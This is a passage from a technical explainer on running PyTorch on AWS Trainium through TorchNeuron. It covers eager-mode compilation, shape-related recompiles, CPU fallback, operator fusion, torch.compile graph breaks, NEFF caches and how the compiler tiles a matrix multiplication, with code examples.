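The first option is more convenient when a program's libraries call `torch.compile` internally, because the default also applies to calls that don't specify a backend. Setting `dynamic=False` makes PyTorch compile separately for each input shape. PyTorchKR describes this setting as mandatory because TorchNeuron's compiler path doesn't yet support graphs that accept varying shapes. The compiled example in *Introducing TorchNeuron*, the launch post on PyTorch's blog, omits it. That example probably works while every batch has the same shape, but a smaller final batch could cause problems.

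### Code that needs more than a new name

Programs written for Nvidia GPUs often call `torch.cuda` to set seeds, measure memory or wait for the chip to finish. Most of these calls have a general equivalent:

```python
# before
torch.cuda.manual_seed_all(0)
torch.cuda.synchronize()
peak = torch.cuda.max_memory_allocated()

# after
torch.manual_seed(0)
torch.accelerator.synchronize()
peak = torch.accelerator.max_memory_allocated()
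```

The old CUDA calls fail in different ways on a Trainium server. `torch.cuda.synchronize()` stops the program with an error, but PyTorch silently ignores the call that sets the seed, and the memory function returns zero. A port may therefore run to the end without a fixed seed or with meaningless memory figures in its logs, so it's worth searching the whole program for `cuda` instead of waiting for errors.

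CUDA kernels are harder to replace, as are kernels in Triton, a Python-based language used mostly for GPU kernels. The dispatcher can't redirect them to Trainium code, because they bypass PyTorch's standard operators. The programmer has to go back to standard PyTorch operators or write a replacement in NKI. Libraries built around such kernels have the same problem. One example is `flash-attn`, a GPU library for attention, the step in which a language model weighs the other words in a text:

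```python
# before
from flash_attn import flash_attn_func
out = flash_attn_func(q, k, v, causal=True)

# after
import torch.nn.functional as F
q, k, v = (t.transpose(1, 2) for t in (q, k, v))
out = F.scaled_dot_product_attention(q, k, v, is_causal=True)
out = out.transpose(1, 2)
```

The replacement is an ordinary PyTorch function, but it expects its input dimensions in a different order, which is why the code calls `transpose`. The two versions also treat `causal` differently when `q` and `k` have different lengths, so the substitution is only safe when the lengths match. Someone who knows the model has to check details like these. The new version may also be slower than the kernel it replaces.

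Amazon's own customer examples include some code changes. Schultz writes that early adopters moved to Trainium "without rewriting their code", but also that Cartesia, a voice AI company, ran its inference software with "minimal changes". Both can be true, but the second statement gives a buyer a better idea of what to expect.

Sometimes a user's script can stay the same because someone else has changed a library it uses. AWS says that Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, runs on TorchNeuron "with no Neuron-specific path". Yet the Diffusers commit *Add AWS Neuron (Trainium/Inferentia) as an officially supported device* lists "neuron-specific changes in the pipeline". Older versions of Diffusers don't include those changes, so users may have to upgrade the library before changing the device name.

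## How does TorchNeuron run operations one at a time?

In eager mode, PyTorch issues operators one by one. TorchNeuron compiles each operator into its own small program and keeps that program for later calls. It needs a compiler even in this mode because a Trainium chip runs only NEFF files.

Eager mode on an Nvidia GPU mostly avoids this step. Nvidia's libraries contain precompiled matrix-multiplication kernels, and PyTorch supplies the matrix sizes when it starts a kernel. *PyTorch + CUDA vs. XLA + TPU* (jifengwu2k, 2026) argues that the advantage of Amazon's approach is that one compiler and runtime can serve several frameworks.

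### From operator to NEFF

Take a layer with a 1024 × 4096 parameter matrix W and a batch X of 32 rows. Python reaches `torch.mm(X, W)`, and the dispatcher passes the call to TorchNeuron. Going by AWS's description, this happens next:

1. TorchNeuron checks whether it already has a program for this operator with these shapes and number types. If so, it skips to step 4.
2. It lowers the operator to StableHLO, a hardware-neutral format for tensor programs. (To lower code is to translate it into a form closer to the machine.)
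3. The Neuron Compiler turns the StableHLO into a NEFF.
4. TorchNeuron adds the operation to a queue and returns Y to Python without waiting for the result. The chip works through the queue in order.

The StableHLO for this multiplication looks roughly like this:

```mlir
func.func @main(%x: tensor<32x1024xf32>, %w: tensor<1024x4096xf32>)
    -> tensor<32x4096xf32> {
  %y = stablehlo.dot_general %x, %w, contracting_dims = [1] x [0]
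     : (tensor<32x1024xf32>, tensor<1024x4096xf32>) -> tensor<32x4096xf32>
  return %y : tensor<32x4096xf32>
}
```

The sizes are part of the program, so a batch of 8 rows needs a different program even though the Python line is the same. According to *NCC_EMOD025*, AWS's help page for a compiler error, the compiler requires a fixed size for every dimension and rejects any dimension whose size can vary, even one with a known upper limit. Fixed sizes make it easier to plan in advance which data to move into on-chip memory and when.

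### Why the first batch is slow

On the first batch, every combination of operator and shape is new, so the program has to wait while each one compiles. If a model uses 150 such combinations and each takes two seconds to compile (both numbers are invented), compilation adds five minutes to the first training step. The second step has the same shapes, so it needs no compilation.

A language model may contain 32 layers with identical shapes, whose operators lower to identical StableHLO, so only the first layer should need the compiler. TorchNeuron also saves compiled programs on disk, so a restarted script can often skip most of the wait for compilation.

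Timings from short runs are easy to misread for the same reason. *Does Your Model Run on AWS Trainium?* (Corvoysier, 2026) presents Hugging Face's public lookup of popular models, with the time each took to run on Trainium. Those times include compilation, so they give little idea of how fast a model runs once its programs are compiled.

### When the last batch is smaller

Suppose a training set has 1,000 items and the batch size is 32. One epoch (a full pass through the data) has 31 full batches, which cover 992 items, and a last batch of 8. For the layer above, the first epoch goes like this:

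| Operation | Batch 1 (32 items) | Batches 2–31 (32 items) | Batch 32 (8 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, XW | Compile | Reuse | Compile |
| Gradient for W, Xᵀ(∂L/∂Y) | Compile | Reuse | Compile |
| Gradient for X, (∂L/∂Y)Wᵀ | Compile | Reuse | Compile |
| Optimizer's update of W | Compile | Reuse | Reuse |

The gradient for W is a 1024 × 4096 matrix for either batch size, but TorchNeuron still needs a new program to compute it because the two matrices the program multiplies have changed shape. The optimizer works only with W, its gradient and its running averages, which keep their shapes.

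In the second epoch, both sets of programs already exist, so the last batch no longer causes a delay. In eager mode, the last batch therefore adds roughly one extra round of compilation in total, which is significant in a ten-minute experiment but hardly matters in a week of training.

The easiest fix is to drop the last batch:

```python
loader = DataLoader(dataset, batch_size=32, shuffle=True, drop_last=True)
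```

This leaves out 8 of the 1,000 items, or 0.8%, in each epoch. If the data is shuffled, the 8 items differ each time, so the model still trains on all the data over time.

Dropping items is a bad idea when measuring a finished model's accuracy, because the score then ignores part of the test set. Padding keeps every item. The code below fills a short batch up to 32 rows, assuming each item is a single row of numbers:

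```python
import torch.nn.functional as F

missing = 32 - inputs.shape[0]
if missing > 0:
    inputs = F.pad(inputs, (0, 0, 0, missing))          # add rows of zeros
    targets = F.pad(targets, (0, missing), value=-100)  # mark them as padding
inputs, targets = inputs.to("neuron"), targets.to("neuron")
```

By default, PyTorch's `CrossEntropyLoss` ignores targets of -100 and averages over the remaining items, so the 24 extra rows don't affect the loss. An accuracy count has to leave them out too. The code pads the batch before moving it to `neuron` because on the chip, `F.pad` would be another operator with a new shape. If the model uses batch normalization, dropping the batch is safer, because in training those layers compute averages across the whole batch and rows of zeros would distort them.

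GPU users also encounter this problem with `torch.compile`. In the PyTorch forum thread *Extreme slowdowns due to dataloading when using compile*, a user reported long stretches when a compiled model trained four times slower than the uncompiled one. The cause was that `drop_last` was off, not slow data loading as the user had suspected.

### When every input has a different shape

Text can cause more pauses in eager mode than a short last batch does, because it can introduce hundreds of shapes. If the sentences in a dataset range from 1 to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and each batch is as long as its longest sentence, TorchNeuron may have to compile the same operators for hundreds of lengths. Padding every batch up to 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens limits this to four lengths. The chip wastes some arithmetic on the padding, but the pauses for compilation stop early in the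 run.

Text generation has a similar problem. A language model usually stores intermediate results for the tokens so far in a "KV cache", which grows by one entry with each new token. If the tensors grow too, the attention operators can receive 500 different shapes during a 500-token answer. A static KV cache avoids this by reserving space at the start for the longest allowed text and masking the unused part. PyTorchKR reports that Hugging Face and AWS both strongly recommend padding and static caches.

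Google Cloud gives much the same advice for its TPUs, where PyTorch/XLA works best when a program compiles once and runs often. A new shape is less disruptive in TorchNeuron's eager mode than in a lazy system, because it affects single operators and not a graph of the whole training step. But as PyTorchKR points out, the fixed-shape restriction remains, and in eager mode it causes a pause instead of an error.

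### How Python runs ahead of the chip

After `torch.mm(X, W)`, Python can issue the next operator before the chip has computed Y, because it only needs Y's shape and number type, which follow from the inputs. TorchNeuron queues each operation immediately, so the chip can start on it while Python prepares the next one. PyTorch/XLA instead waits until the program closes the graph.

With the queue, the total time depends mostly on whichever is slower, Python or the chip. Suppose Python takes time h to issue an operator and the chip takes time d to run it. If Python waited for every result, n operators would take n(h + d). With the queue, they take about n × max(h, d) + min(h, d).

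For 1,000 operators with h = 20 microseconds and d = 100, the queue cuts the total from 120 milliseconds to about 100, and the chip is almost always busy. If the operators are small and d is only 5 microseconds, the total is about 20 milliseconds, and the chip is idle for three quarters of it. A faster chip wouldn't help in that case, because Python can't issue work quickly enough. (These times are only for illustration.)

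In Amazon's older software, users could turn on asynchronous execution with the variable `NEURON_RT_ASYNC_EXEC_MAX_INFLIGHT_REQUESTS`. AWS removed that mode in Neuron 2.31 and replaced it with explicit functions for asynchronous work, so the variable no longer has this effect.

### What it costs to print a tensor

`print(loss)` needs the actual number. AWS says TorchNeuron synchronizes at that point, meaning that Python waits for the chip to finish, and TorchNeuron then copies the tensor to the host (the server's main processor and memory). A 32-bit loss is only 4 bytes, so the wait matters more than the copy. While Python waits, it can't issue operators ahead of the chip, so the chip then has nothing to do until Python issues more.

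The same thing happens with `loss.item()`, and with an `if loss > 10:` statement, because Python can't choose a branch without the value. To keep a record of the loss without stopping at every batch, a program can add up the losses on the chip and fetch the sum occasionally:

```python
total = torch.zeros((), device="neuron")

for step, (inputs, targets) in enumerate(dataloader, start=1):
    ...                                  # training step as before
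    total += loss.detach()               # stays on the chip
    if step % 100 == 0:
        print(total.item() / 100)        # one wait per 100 batches
        total.zero_()
```

Timing code needs the opposite treatment. A clock around a single operator mostly measures how long Python took to put it in the queue, so the program has to wait for the chip before it reads the clock. It should also run a few steps beforehand to get compilation out of the way:

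```python
for _ in range(5):
    train_step()                         # compile first
torch.accelerator.synchronize()
start = time.perf_counter()
for _ in range(100):
    train_step()
torch.accelerator.synchronize()
print((time.perf_counter() - start) / 100)
```

For debugging, these waits are a minor drawback compared with the extra compilation that a print could cause under PyTorch/XLA. The XLA-based package offered eager execution, but as a debugging mode that users turned on with `NEURON_USE_EAGER_DEBUG_MODE=1`, a setting that appears in AWS's *PyTorch Neuron (torch-neuronx) for Training Troubleshooting Guide*.

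Some outside evidence suggests that the new mode works as intended. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis tested Trainium3 for a couple of weeks, and Chen and Patel (2026) report in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that Trainium now runs PyTorch "the way PyTorch users expect, in eager mode". They call the experience great, but they also ran into a couple of bugs and consider the software far less mature than CUDA.

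### CPU fallback

TorchNeuron doesn't have Trainium code for every PyTorch operator. In eager mode, when it meets one that it can't run on the chip, it runs the operator on the host processor and prints a warning. The model keeps working, which is convenient for a first test. The cost is a detour:

1. Python waits until the chip has computed the operator's inputs.
2. TorchNeuron copies the inputs to the host.
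3. The host processor computes the result.
4. TorchNeuron copies the result back to the chip, and the program continues.

Copying large tensors is slow. If a language model processes 32 texts of 2,048 tokens, with 4,096 numbers per token in a 16-bit format, a tensor holding those numbers takes up 537 MB. Moving it to the host and back takes about 21 milliseconds, assuming the link between host and chip carries 50 GB per second. Trainium2 can read the same tensor from its own HBM and write it back in about 0.4 milliseconds. If the missing operator appears once in each of 32 layers, the copies alone add about 0.7 seconds to every forward pass.

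Small tensors are quick to copy, but Python still has to wait for the chip each time, as it does when printing a tensor. Training can also cause fallbacks that inference doesn't, because some operators have separate gradient operators, and there may be Trainium code for one but not the other.

Fallback isn't unusual for a new chip. *Supported Operations* for Torch-Spyre, the software for running PyTorch on IBM's Spyre chip, lists `argmax`, `argmin` and `cumsum` as operators that run on the CPU. `argmax` finds the position of the largest number, and language models often use it to pick the next token.

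The warning is the easiest sign of a fallback, but it can get lost in a long log, so it helps to run one batch before a long job and search the output. AWS also has a table of supported operators, with advice on detecting fallbacks.

A profiler can show how much time fallbacks take. Starting with Neuron 2.33, AWS's Neuron Explorer shows transfers between host and chip and links each one to the PyTorch operation that triggered it (this requires Neuron Driver 2.31 or later). A copy to the host in the middle of the forward pass, where the program doesn't print or read any values, probably comes from a fallback. The fix is to replace the operator with supported ones or, if it's important enough, to write an NKI kernel for it.

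### Adaptive Eager Execution

Running each operator as a separate program is slow for models with many small operators. The optional Adaptive Eager Execution feature reduces the number of programs. Since Python runs ahead of the chip, several operators may be waiting in the queue at once, and TorchNeuron fuses each suitable sequence of them into a single operator call. AWS calls these "eligible sequences" in its overview but doesn't list which operators qualify.

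Suppose a program multiplies two matrices, adds a constant, sets negative values to zero and then computes a loss. If TorchNeuron fuses the addition and the zeroing, the chip runs the multiplication, then the fused step, then the loss. The steps run in the same order as in the Python program, so each one has its inputs ready.

The fused step also avoids writing an intermediate result to HBM and reading it back, which saves about 0.4 milliseconds on Trainium2 for the 537 MB tensor above. For a 32 × 4096 tensor of 32-bit numbers, this saves less than half a microsecond, so most of any gain must come from starting one program instead of two.

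Fusion can change the results slightly because it can change how often the chip rounds. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has so few digits that, between 256 and 512, it can only represent even numbers. Take 256 + 1 + 1:

- As two separate operators that each return a bfloat16 number, 256 + 1 gives 257, which rounds to 256. Adding 1 again gives 256 again.
- As one fused operator that keeps the intermediate result in 32 bits, the sum is 258, which bfloat16 can represent.

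The fused answer is the better one here, but anyone comparing Trainium's results with those of another chip should expect small differences and may want to leave fusion off. In an older overview of its PyTorch software, AWS promised that the feature maintains "functional accuracy and debuggability", while the TorchNeuron documentation now warns of small numerical differences. These statements can both be true if "functional accuracy" means that the model works equally well, without matching every digit.

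Fusion also complicates debugging. If a program prints a tensor between two operators, TorchNeuron has to produce the tensor's value first, so it can't fuse across that point. Since fusion affects rounding, adding a `print` could change the last digits of the numbers the programmer is trying to inspect.

Simpson promotes a "new adaptive eager mode with improved performance" in the launch post, but a user who copies the post's training loop won't get it. AWS leaves it off by default in Neuron 2.33. To turn it on, the user has to set an environment variable before the script starts:

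```bash
TORCH_NEURONX_ENABLE_CONCATENATION=1 python train.py
```

By 3 December 2026, AWS had released Neuron 2.34, so users of that version should check whether the default has changed.

It's unclear how much speed the feature adds. AWS writes that eager mode with fusion "delivers good performance without compilation overhead", but gives no measurement. The claim about compilation can't be literally true, since the chip needs a compiled program for a fused sequence too. AWS presumably means that users avoid the long wait for `torch.compile` to process a whole model. Amazon Science's *The science behind TorchNeuron, Amazon’s new PyTorch backend for AWS Trainium chips* (2026) credits "runtime optimizations" with helping models run efficiently, but is no more specific about fusion. Users can measure the difference by timing the same model with the variable on and off, after enough warm-up steps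 for both versions to finish compiling.

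## How does torch.compile turn a whole model into one program for the chip?

With `torch.compile`, TorchNeuron compiles a whole graph of operators into one NEFF, so a trained model can run as a single program. Training needs at least two programs, one for the forward pass and one for the backward pass.

The line `torch.compile(model, backend="neuron")` returns almost immediately. The real work starts when the program first runs the model on a batch, because the compiler needs to know the shapes of the inputs. AWS divides this work into four stages:

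1. TorchDynamo, the part of PyTorch that captures code for compilation, reads the model's Python bytecode and collects the tensor operators in an FX graph.
2. AOT Autograd ("AOT" stands for ahead of time) produces separate forward and backward graphs.
3. The Neuron backend lowers these graphs to StableHLO.
4. The Neuron Compiler turns each one into a NEFF.

### A two-layer network, stage by stage

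This small network multiplies a batch by one matrix, sets negative values to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix:

```python
class TwoLayer(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.W1 = torch.nn.Parameter(0.02 * torch.randn(1024, 4096))
        self.W2 = torch.nn.Parameter(0.02 * torch.randn(4096, 10))

    def forward(self, x):
        h = torch.relu(x @ self.W1)
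        return h @ self.W2

model = TwoLayer().to("neuron")
model = torch.compile(model, backend="neuron", dynamic=False)
```

Suppose the first batch has 32 rows of 1024 numbers. Python has already translated `forward` into bytecode, a list of simple instructions. TorchDynamo goes through these instructions with stand-in tensors, which have a shape and a number type but no values. Ordinary Python steps, such as looking up `self.W1`, don't appear in the graph. Only the tensor operators remain:

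| Result | Operator | Inputs | Shape of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Matrix multiplication | X, W1 | 32 × 4096 |
| H | `relu` | A | 32 × 4096 |
| Y | Matrix multiplication | H, W2 | 32 × 10 |

TorchDynamo then rewrites the bytecode to call the compiled graph. According to the online survey *torch.compile*, later calls run the compiled code directly if the inputs pass a set of checks. PyTorch/XLA, by contrast, recorded the graph again for every batch.

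In the second stage, AOT Autograd works out the gradients before the chip has computed anything. If G stands for ∂L/∂Y, the backward graph contains four computations:

- ∂L/∂W2 = HᵀG
- ∂L/∂H = G W2ᵀ
- ∂L/∂A, which equals ∂L/∂H where H is positive and 0 elsewhere
- ∂L/∂W1 = Xᵀ(∂L/∂A)

Two of these use H, so the forward graph has to return H as well as Y.

For the third stage, TorchNeuron includes its own copy of an importer from torch-mlir, an open-source project that translates PyTorch graphs into MLIR. MLIR is a common framework for the intermediate formats that compilers use, and StableHLO is one such format. The forward graph comes out roughly like this:

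```mlir
func.func @forward(%x: tensor<32x1024xf32>, %w1: tensor<1024x4096xf32>,
                   %w2: tensor<4096x10xf32>)
    -> (tensor<32x10xf32>, tensor<32x4096xf32>) {
  %zero = stablehlo.constant dense<0.0> : tensor<32x4096xf32>
  %a = stablehlo.dot_general %x, %w1, contracting_dims = [1] x [0]
     : (tensor<32x1024xf32>, tensor<1024x4096xf32>) -> tensor<32x4096xf32>
  %h = stablehlo.maximum %a, %zero : tensor<32x4096xf32>
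  %y = stablehlo.dot_general %h, %w2, contracting_dims = [1] x [0]
     : (tensor<32x4096xf32>, tensor<4096x10xf32>) -> tensor<32x10xf32>
  return %y, %h : tensor<32x10xf32>, tensor<32x4096xf32>
}
```

The `relu` has become a maximum with zero. If the model calls an NKI kernel that the programmer has registered as a custom operator, the kernel goes into the graph too.

Finally, the Neuron Compiler optimizes each graph for a particular family of instances and writes a NEFF, which the Neuron Runtime loads onto the chip. Since the compiler has the whole graph, it can have the chip apply the `relu` while A is still in on-chip memory. During training, the chip still has to keep H (about half a megabyte here) for the backward pass. An inference graph doesn't return H, so H may never reach HBM.

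In eager mode without fusion, the same network needs three operator calls for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. With `torch.compile`, the chip runs two programs.

The code above compiles only the model, so the loss and the optimizer's update still run in eager mode, outside these two programs. A programmer can bring the loss into the graph by compiling a function that calls both the model and `loss_fn`. PyTorch/XLA compiled the whole training step by default, so a team that moves from it to a single `torch.compile` call may give the compiler less of the step to optimize.

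### What TorchInductor does on GPUs

The first two stages are part of PyTorch and work the same way on an Nvidia GPU. After that, PyTorch normally passes the graphs to TorchInductor, its default compiler, which usually turns each graph into a series of kernels. TorchInductor groups neighbouring operators and generates a Triton kernel for each group, but often uses Nvidia's own libraries for large matrix multiplications.

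TorchNeuron replaces TorchInductor with the last two stages above, which produce one NEFF for the whole graph. AWS doesn't explain why, but Amazon already had a compiler that accepts whole graphs, and the Triton kernels that TorchInductor writes for GPUs would not have helped.

Advice about tuning `torch.compile` on GPUs only partly applies to Trainium. Advice about capturing a model cleanly still holds, because TorchDynamo does that on both chips. Settings such as `mode="max-autotune"` are for TorchInductor, so a port should leave them out unless AWS's reference for the Neuron backend lists them as supported. GPU speed-ups are also a poor guide, because gains like the "often 2–3×" described in the course notes *torch.compile Internals* come from TorchInductor's Triton kernels.

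### Graph breaks

TorchDynamo can't capture everything that Python can do. Suppose the programmer adds a rule to the network that halves H when its average is too high:

```python
def forward(self, x):
    h = torch.relu(x @ self.W1)
    if h.mean() > 1:
        h = h / 2
    return h @ self.W2
```

The stand-in tensors have no values, so TorchDynamo can't tell which way the `if` will go. It ends the graph there, which PyTorch calls a graph break. The program then runs as follows:

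1. The chip runs a first graph, which computes H and compares its average with 1.
2. Python waits for the answer and chooses a branch.
3. TorchDynamo captures the rest of the function from that point as a new graph, either with the division or without it. It compiles each version the first time the program needs it.

The result is still correct, unlike with Amazon's early tracing tools, which kept only one branch. But in training, each of the three graphs also needs a backward graph, so the model can require six NEFFs instead of two. The compiler can't optimize across the break, and the chip may sit idle while Python waits for the comparison.

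PyTorch also lists many built-in Python functions and calls to C code as causes of graph breaks. A `print` call left in the model can cause one too.

AWS recommends `fullgraph=True` for the best performance. As Modal (2025) explains, the setting makes PyTorch raise an error where it would otherwise split the graph, so the programmer can find the break and remove it. It doesn't speed up a graph by itself. Running the script with `TORCH_LOGS="graph_breaks"` lists the breaks without stopping the program.

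In the example, `torch.where` can replace the `if`:

```python
h = torch.where(h.mean() > 1, h / 2, h)
```

The chip now does the division for every batch and then picks one of the two results. This wastes a little arithmetic but keeps the model in one graph. It wouldn't be worth doing if one branch contained half the model.

### Operators that the backend can't lower

When the Neuron backend doesn't support a PyTorch operator, TorchDynamo still recognizes the operator and puts it in the graph. The backend can't translate it into StableHLO, so compilation fails by default. In eager mode, TorchNeuron would run the same operator on the CPU and print a warning.

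A model that runs in eager mode may therefore fail to compile. A team evaluating Trainium should try `torch.compile` early, since AWS recommends it for production.

There are a few ways around a missing operator. The programmer can write the same calculation with supported operators or provide an NKI kernel. A quicker option is to keep one function out of the graph:

```python
@torch.compiler.disable
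def unusual_step(h):
    ...                # runs in eager mode
```

This deliberately creates a graph break. TorchNeuron compiles the code before and after the function, and the function can use the CPU fallback. The graph break can't be combined with `fullgraph=True`, and copying data to and from the host may cancel out the benefit of compiling the rest.

Compilation can also fail in the fourth stage, after the backend has lowered every operator. AWS's *Component Release Notes for Neuron Graph Compiler* (2026) list about 20 fixes for compilation errors in the October release. One fixed a crash with Mamba models, a type of language model, under `torch.compile`, and another fixed an error with cumulative sums that needed more than 24 GB of intermediate memory. When an input graph is invalid, the compiler now identifies the faulty instruction instead of reporting an internal error.

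### What triggers another compilation

A compiled graph is valid only for certain inputs. FuriosaAI's *how pytorch handles dynamic tensor shapes* shows with a short example that FX graphs record the exact shape and number type of each tensor. The compiler may have relied on those details, so PyTorch runs quick checks, called "guards", before each graph. For the two-layer network, one guard checks that X is a 32 × 1024 tensor of 32-bit numbers. If a guard fails, PyTorch looks for another compiled version that fits, and captures a new graph if there is none.

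This means a short last batch causes a longer delay than in eager mode. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, the final batch of 8 triggers a second compilation of the whole model, forward and backward. If the first compilation took five minutes, the second may take about as long, so dropping or padding that batch matters more with torch.compile.

On a GPU, when an input's shape changes, PyTorch by default tries to compile a graph in which the changed dimension can vary. The Neuron Compiler rejects such graphs, so the code above sets `dynamic=False`.

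Recent releases of PyTorch keep up to eight compiled versions of each function by default. For any further shapes, they run the function in eager mode, or raise an error if `fullgraph=True` is on. A text model that pads its inputs to four lengths stays within the limit. Without padding, it could reach the limit within the first few batches and then run mostly in eager mode, and a user might wrongly blame the chip for the slowdown.

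### The two caches on disk

PyTorch's record of compiled graphs disappears when the program ends. TorchNeuron keeps two longer-lived caches on disk:

| Cache | Contents | Variable that sets its location |
|---|---|---|
| NEFF cache | Finished programs for the chip | `TORCH_NEURONX_NEFF_CACHE_DIR` |
| StableHLO cache | Lowered graphs, from both eager mode and `torch.compile` | `TORCH_NEURONX_HLO_CACHE_DIR` |

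After a restart, TorchDynamo normally has to capture the model again, although PyTorch has an optional cache for this step too. Running the Neuron Compiler is usually the slowest part, and a match in the NEFF cache makes it unnecessary.

TorchNeuron finds a NEFF by a key made from three things: the bytes of the lowered graph, the compiler's configuration and the compiler's version. The name of the model and the location of the script don't matter. Here is how that works out for the two-layer network:

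| Change | New NEFF needed? |
|---|---|
| The optimizer updates W1 and W2 | No, they are inputs to the graph |
| The user loads a different checkpoint with the same shapes | No, for the same reason |
| The batch has 8 rows instead of 32 | Yes |
| The program evaluates the model under `torch.no_grad()` | Yes, because the graph no longer returns H |
| The programmer changes a fixed number in the code, such as `h / 2` to `h / 3` | Yes |
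| The user installs a new version of the Neuron Compiler | Yes, for every graph |

Hugging Face's cache for the older XLA-based software was more sensitive to changes. According to the *AWS Trainium & Inferentia documentation*, its key included the checkpoint revision and the version of Hugging Face's Optimum Neuron library, so a new checkpoint could require compilation even if the calculation was the same.

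To let several machines share finished NEFFs, AWS suggests pointing the NEFF cache variable at a shared drive, such as one from Amazon's FSx storage service. Once one server has compiled a model, the others can load the result if they use the same compiler version and settings. vLLM Neuron, the plug-in for serving language models, has its own version of this shared cache. According to AWS's *Compilation Cache*, the plug-in also coordinates processes on one server so that they compile each graph only once.

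Cached programs can make debugging harder. AWS's *Neuron Explorer Environment Variables* warns that a NEFF from the cache lacks the information that links the chip's instructions to an NKI kernel's source code. To get it, the user has to turn on `NKI_DEBUG_INFO` and compile again. Pointing the cache variable at an empty folder is a simple way to force the recompile.

### Compiling without a chip

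The Neuron Compiler runs on an ordinary processor, so a team doesn't have to pay for Trainium while it compiles. In compile-only mode, TorchNeuron compiles each operation but never runs it:

```bash
export TORCH_NEURONX_COMPILE_ONLY=1
export NEURON_RT_FAKE_INSTANCE_TYPE=trn2.48xlarge    # the target
export TORCH_NEURONX_NEFF_CACHE_DIR=/shared/neffs
python train.py
```

The second line specifies the instance to compile for, since the machine has no Trainium chip to detect. The third line names a shared folder so that a Trainium server can later start from the finished NEFFs. A program can also turn on the mode itself by calling `torch_neuronx.compiler.compile_only()`.

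Automated tests can use this to catch an unsupported operator before anyone rents a chip. They can't check whether the results are right, because a compile-only run produces no results. It may also miss code when a graph break depends on data. In the example with the `if`, the program never computes the average of H, so a compile-only run may miss one of the two branches. The Trainium server would then have to compile that branch during the real run.

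### When compilation pays for itself

Compilation delays the first step and makes later steps faster. If C is the compile time, e the time per step in eager mode and c the time per compiled step, then N steps take N × e in eager mode and C + N × c with `torch.compile`. The two are equal when

N = C / (e − c)

In a hypothetical example, compilation takes 300 seconds, an eager step takes 0.5 seconds and a compiled step takes 0.2 seconds. The two modes break even after 300 / (0.5 − 0.2) = 1,000 steps, when each has taken 500 seconds. A 100-step test takes 50 seconds in eager mode and 320 seconds with compilation. A run of 100,000 steps takes almost 14 hours in eager mode and about 5 hours and 40 minutes with compilation.

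The answer changes a lot with the inputs (these figures are invented too):

| Situation | Compile time | Time saved per step | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 300 s | 0.3 s | 1,000 steps |
| Four padded text lengths with the same average saving | 1,200 s | 0.3 s | 4,000 steps |
| A compiled step of 0.45 s | 300 s | 0.05 s | 6,000 steps |
| NEFFs already in the cache | 10 s | 0.3 s | 34 steps |

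Real compile times vary widely. AWS says large graphs can take more than several minutes to compile for vLLM Neuron. Hugging Face gives 30 to 60 minutes for large models on the older software. At 0.3 seconds saved per step, it would take 6,000 to 12,000 steps to make up that time.

Compilation has become faster since then. In the October release notes, AWS reports that one large backward graph for a mixture-of-experts model (a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token) compiled more than 20 times faster in internal benchmarks. That is an extreme case, but another improvement cut total compile time across Amazon's benchmarks by about 12%, and by up to 22% for individual models.

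Users can also reduce compile time by compiling less. AWS suggests a mixed mode, in which most of the model runs in eager mode and `torch.compile` handles only the parts that matter most for speed. If a language model has 32 identical layers, a programmer can compile one layer instead of the whole model, and PyTorch can reuse the result for all 32. The chip then has to start at least 32 programs per forward pass, and the compiler can't optimize across layers.

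Since eager mode also compiles each operator on first use, C should be the extra compile time compared with eager mode. If eager mode spends 200 seconds compiling operators in the example above, C is only 100 seconds, and `torch.compile` saves time overall after about 334 steps. To measure this fairly, a user should start both versions with empty caches and record the time of the first step separately.

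## Which parts of the older Neuron SDK does TorchNeuron still depend on?

TorchNeuron replaces only the PyTorch layer of the Neuron SDK. Below that layer, it uses the same compiler, runtime and driver as the older XLA-based package, so a bug or speed-up in any of them also affects TorchNeuron.

| Layer | PyTorch/XLA path | TorchNeuron |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch device | `xla` | `neuron` |
| What the compiler receives | One graph for everything up to the step marker | Single operators, or graphs from `torch.compile` |
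| Format of that input | HLO, XLA's own format | StableHLO |
| Compiler | Neuron Compiler (`neuronx-cc`) | The same |
| Hand-written kernels | NKI | The same |
| Compiled file | NEFF | The same |
| Runtime and driver | Neuron Runtime (`libnrt`) and Neuron Driver | The same |

The lower layers don't need PyTorch. For example, in *Compile NEFF Executables from NKI Kernels*, jifengwu2k (2026) writes a matrix multiplication in NumPy style, saves it as an HLO file, and compiles it into a NEFF with a single `neuronx-cc` command.

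### How the compiler handles a matrix multiplication

Each NeuronCore has four engines that work in parallel, according to AWS's *About Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI)*:

- The Tensor Engine does matrix multiplications and convolutions.
- The Vector Engine combines several inputs, or reduces many numbers to a few, as normalization does.
- The Scalar Engine applies a function to each number separately.
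- The GpSimd Engine consists of small general-purpose processors for custom operations.

Two on-chip memories sit between HBM and the engines. The State Buffer (SBUF) holds the data that the engines are working on, and the Partial Sum Buffer (PSUM) adds up the results of matrix multiplications. Unlike CPU and GPU caches, these memories rely on software to decide which data to keep in them.

Take a layer that multiplies a batch X of 128 × 1024 numbers by a parameter matrix W of 1024 × 4096 and sets negative results to zero, all in a 16-bit format. AWS's *Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI)* divides the compiler's work into four stages:

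1. The compiler simplifies the graph, for example by merging operators or calculating constants in advance. It uses XLA for this, so TorchNeuron has removed PyTorch/XLA from the path but not XLA itself.
2. It rewrites the graph as loops over small blocks, called tiles. One Tensor Engine instruction multiplies a 128 × 128 tile by a 128 × 512 tile, so this layer needs 64 of them.
3. It maps the contents of the loops to instructions for particular engines. The multiplications go to the Tensor Engine, and the zeroing can go to the Scalar Engine.
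4. It assigns each tile a place in on-chip memory and decides the order of the instructions.

In Python-like pseudocode, the result looks roughly like this:

```python
for n in range(8):                     # 512 columns of W at a time
    cols = slice(512*n, 512*(n+1))
    total = zeros(128, 512)            # in PSUM
    for k in range(8):                 # 128 rows of W at a time
        rows = slice(128*k, 128*(k+1))
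        total += X[:, rows] @ W[rows, cols]    # Tensor Engine
    Y[:, cols] = maximum(total, 0)     # Scalar Engine, then to HBM
```

X takes up only 262 KB, so it can stay in SBUF throughout. Each tile of W is loaded from HBM once. The sum stays in PSUM until all eight products have been added, and its value before zeroing is never written to HBM.

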